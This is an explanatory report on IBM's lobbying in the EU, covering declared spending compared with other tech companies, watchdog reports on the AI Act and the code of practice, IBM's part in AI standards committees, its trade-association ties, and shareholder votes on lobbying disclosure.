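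Ten companies accounted for about a third of the industry's lobbying spending. IBM spent €1.75 million, or 1.8% of the industry's total, which placed it joint seventh with Intel, Qualcomm and Vodafone, behind Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Huawei and Amazon.

IBM had more lobbyists than some companies that spent far more on lobbying. It had 6.75 full-time equivalents, compared with about five each at Google and Amazon and 4.5 at Apple. Google declared more than €1 million per lobbyist, four times as much as IBM, partly because it paid twelve consultancies €1.28 million.

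Much of the 2021 study is about two laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The study counts 271 contacts between lobbyists and the Commission on these laws, and IBM is not among the 15 organisations with the most. This is unsurprising, since IBM sells mainly to businesses and doesn't run a big social network or app store. The study's criticisms of targeted advertising have little to do with IBM for the same reason.

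The industry's declared spending has risen since then. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, put it at €113 million and attributed most of the increase to the largest companies. In October 2025 the two groups put it at €151 million, 56% more than in 2021.

IBM, by contrast, still declared lobbying costs in the same band as in 2020 in its latest declaration as of December 2025. If we use the bottom of the band, as the two groups do, IBM's share of the industry's spending fell from 1.8% to 1.2%. The industry total also rises when more companies register, so the 56% increase does not measure how much a typical company's spending grew.

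*The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a joint report by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, tracks the lobbying spending of 173 companies and trade associations that declared at least €1 million as of 11 May 2026. The 23 from the technology industry declared a total of €73 million, 57.8% more than the same organisations did in 2020. But the groups selected organisations by their current spending, which excludes any company that had cut its budget to below €1 million. The comparison therefore exaggerates the growth in spending by big technology companies in general.

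The text of the 2026 report doesn't mention IBM. If IBM still declared at least €1.75 million in May 2026, its spending was above the €1 million threshold but well below the average of about €3.2 million for the 23 technology organisations.

| Company | Declared costs in the 2021 study | Lobbyists in 2021 (FTE) | Declared costs in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (then Facebook) | €5.5 million | 14 | €10 million or more |
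| Amazon | €2.75 million | 5 | €9 million |
| Apple | €3.5 million | 4.5 | €8 million |
| Microsoft | €5.25 million | 7.5 | €7 million |
| Qualcomm | €1.75 million | 9 | €4.5 million |
| IBM | €1.75 million | 6.75 | Not named; €1.75 million in its latest declaration as of December 2025 |

Qualcomm is perhaps the most useful comparison, because it declared the same amount as IBM in 2021 and now declares more than twice as much.

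Companies declare these figures themselves, and the two groups do not fully trust them. After the groups complained to the register's staff in 2025, nine companies and associations corrected figures that had been much too low. For the 2026 report, the groups also removed 16 entries that seemed implausibly high. None of the 16 had a Brussels office or passes to the Parliament, and most had held few or no high-level meetings with the Commission. IBM doesn't fit that description, since its 2021 entry listed four passes and 124 Commission meetings. IBM is also not among the report's examples of companies that may have declared too little.

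American watchdogs' figures don't separate out IBM's spending on AI lobbying either. Public Citizen's February 2026 study counted lobbyists rather than money, and Issue One's totals cover lobbying on every subject.

### Reports on the AI Act

Three of the European reports are specifically about AI and rely more on documents and interviews than on spending figures. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, uses documents from freedom of information requests, about a dozen interviews and MEPs' published meetings.

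Schyns argued that large American companies tried to keep general-purpose AI out of the AI Act. The dispute was over who should carry the legal duties when one company builds a model and another adapts it for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants. Google wanted the duties to fall on the company that adapts the model. Microsoft told the Council's Czech presidency that the Act needed no separate section on general-purpose AI. Schyns cites documents that are good evidence of what Google and Microsoft wanted, but cites no similar document from IBM.

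MEPs had published 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI by mid-January 2023. Google had 28 of them, Microsoft had 14, and the organisations at the bottom of the top ten had nine each. IBM was not in the top ten, so it had at most nine published meetings. The true number could be higher, because most MEPs did not have to publish their meetings at the time.

Schyns mentions IBM once, as a member of the expert group on AI that the Commission set up in 2018. Nearly half of its 52 experts represented businesses. Membership gave them valuable access, since the Commission drew heavily on the group's advice when it drafted the Act. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later complained that the group had deleted its "red lines", meaning uses of AI that it would have ruled out. Schyns does not report what IBM's representative thought of the red lines, and IBM's membership alone does not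 show that it opposed them.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the technology companies in the report for comment. It said that Microsoft declined and that Google and Meta did not answer, but it did not mention a reply from IBM.

*Byte by byte*, which covers the final negotiations of 2023, does not name IBM. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained position papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to EU governments, including a 134-page document in which Meta proposed its own wording for dozens of provisions. It also counted 97 meetings about AI between lobbyists and senior Commission officials that year, 84 of them with companies or trade associations.

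Microsoft wanted the Act to regulate risky applications rather than the underlying technology. IBM publicly supported a risk-based law, which is consistent with Microsoft's position but also with much stricter ones, so that support doesn't show that IBM wanted everything Microsoft did.

The third report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in April 2025, covers the code of practice for general-purpose models. Drawing on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, the groups found that companies developing large models could attend special workshops with the experts drafting the code, while around 350 other organisations were limited to crowded meetings in which they could not unmute themselves. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that companies should not always have to check their models for large-scale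 illegal discrimination. The next draft made that check optional in most cases.

Fifteen American companies were on the list for the workshops. The report names only about half of them, not including IBM. IBM could have been one of the unnamed companies, since it also develops AI models.

IBM does appear in a passage about the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. One of them, Intellera, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which had described itself as "a key partner" to IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The connection is remote, since insiders say the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, and there is no evidence that IBM asked them for anything.

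The Commission rejected the main criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part, Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. His claim is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops, although the Commission could reasonably argue that the drafters needed to talk to the companies that would have to follow the code.

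### IBM and Europe's AI standards

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) has the most specific findings about IBM and AI. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and good supervision, but leaves the technical details to European standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee called JTC 21.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the committee's membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved and added others from posts and conference profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies. Four represented IBM, and Microsoft and Huawei also had four each. The watchdog also counted six former long-time IBM representatives, who may have had other employers by then.

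The group could not confirm every person's membership, and it missed many members. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If IBM had only the four representatives, they made up less than 2% of the committee.

Formal votes on the committee belong to national delegations, so a company's influence depends on more than how many people it has there. A company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies and argue its case in each. Corporate Europe Observatory found IBM on both the French and the British AI committees. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same manager. IBM is large enough to do this, but the expert did not name the company, so the account is not evidence that IBM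 has done it.

International standards may matter more. Over a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to ones from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of these international standards; Microsoft edited two and IBM edited one. When IBM asked in the German lobbying register for European AI standards that largely match ISO's, it was therefore asking the EU to rely on a body of standards it had helped write.

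The European Commission said, however, that one important standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, does not fit the AI Act. The standard addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects disabled applicants might pose little risk to the employer if few of them sue, but it would still harm the applicants.

The disagreement over this standard delayed part of JTC 21's work by more than a year. One of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources blamed pressure from the United States and "Big Tech", without naming IBM. The Commission also said that some other international standards might be suitable, so IBM's request is more reasonable for some standards than for others.

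The Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority on the committee but called this "a functional feature" of technical standards. It added that civil society was better represented there than in work on other product safety laws.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The European Commission named the group as the complainant in its reply to the inquiry. The case record, European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2025), now includes a decision of 25 November 2026 that found no maladministration. The decision covered the Commission's conduct, not that of IBM or any other company.

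### Trade associations and think tanks

Companies also lobby indirectly, through groups they belong to or fund. Bank and colleagues found that IBM's EU register entry did not mention the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank that listed IBM among its "members and project participants". Apple, Microsoft, Huawei, Qualcomm and Vodafone had also left out their links to the think tank. The finding doesn't show how much IBM paid, if anything, or whether it influenced the think tank's work.

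IBM's German subsidiary belongs to Bitkom, whose meetings with the MEP Axel Voss about copyright and generative AI are a clearer case of indirect lobbying. In 2021 Bitkom declared at least €300,000 in EU lobbying costs and 11 lobbyists, equivalent to 4.25 full-time staff. IBM's EU entry doesn't show how much of Bitkom's lobbying IBM paid for.

An association can also take a much firmer position than its members do in public. In September 2022 BSA, a software industry association that Microsoft founded, urged the EU institutions in a letter to reject the proposed rules on general-purpose AI. According to Schyns, it argued that the rules would create disproportionate obligations for developers. The head of an association of small digital businesses told Schyns that big technology companies had asked some of its members to sign the letter. Schyns did not link IBM to it, but an investor in any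 company that pays dues to such an association might well want to know what the money supports.

### The shareholder proposals

The IBM shareholders who asked for a full report on the company's lobbying complained mainly that IBM did not disclose its payments to trade associations, or how much of that money went to lobbying.

The shareholders were asking for more disclosure than the law requires, since IBM's American reports include the share of its dues spent on lobbying only within the quarterly total.

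IBM opposed the proposal, saying it already disclosed enough, did not allow political contributions, and scored well in outside ratings of corporate transparency.

The proponent replied that the American rating IBM cited measures disclosure of political spending, not lobbying. This is a fair objection. Political spending mainly means money for candidates, parties and election campaigns, while lobbying means trying to persuade officials. A company that gives nothing to candidates could get an excellent score while telling investors very little about its trade associations. The ban on political contributions is also a weak answer, because the shareholders were asking about lobbying.

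IBM's claim that it already discloses enough is harder to judge. IBM publishes its yearly US lobbying totals on its website, so investors who only want to know the overall cost have little reason to ask for more. But those worried that an association might oppose an AI law IBM publicly supports would need to know which associations IBM funds, how much it pays them and what it does when it disagrees with them.

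The proposal won 48.1% of the vote in 2023, close to a majority. Support then fell to 33.7% in 2024 and 18.9% in 2025. Some investors may have accepted IBM's argument, but shareholders also became less willing to support social and environmental proposals at many other American companies in those years. The votes don't show which reason mattered more.

IBM's 2026 ballot included no such proposal. The proponents may have given up or reached an agreement with IBM, or IBM may have found grounds to leave the proposal out.
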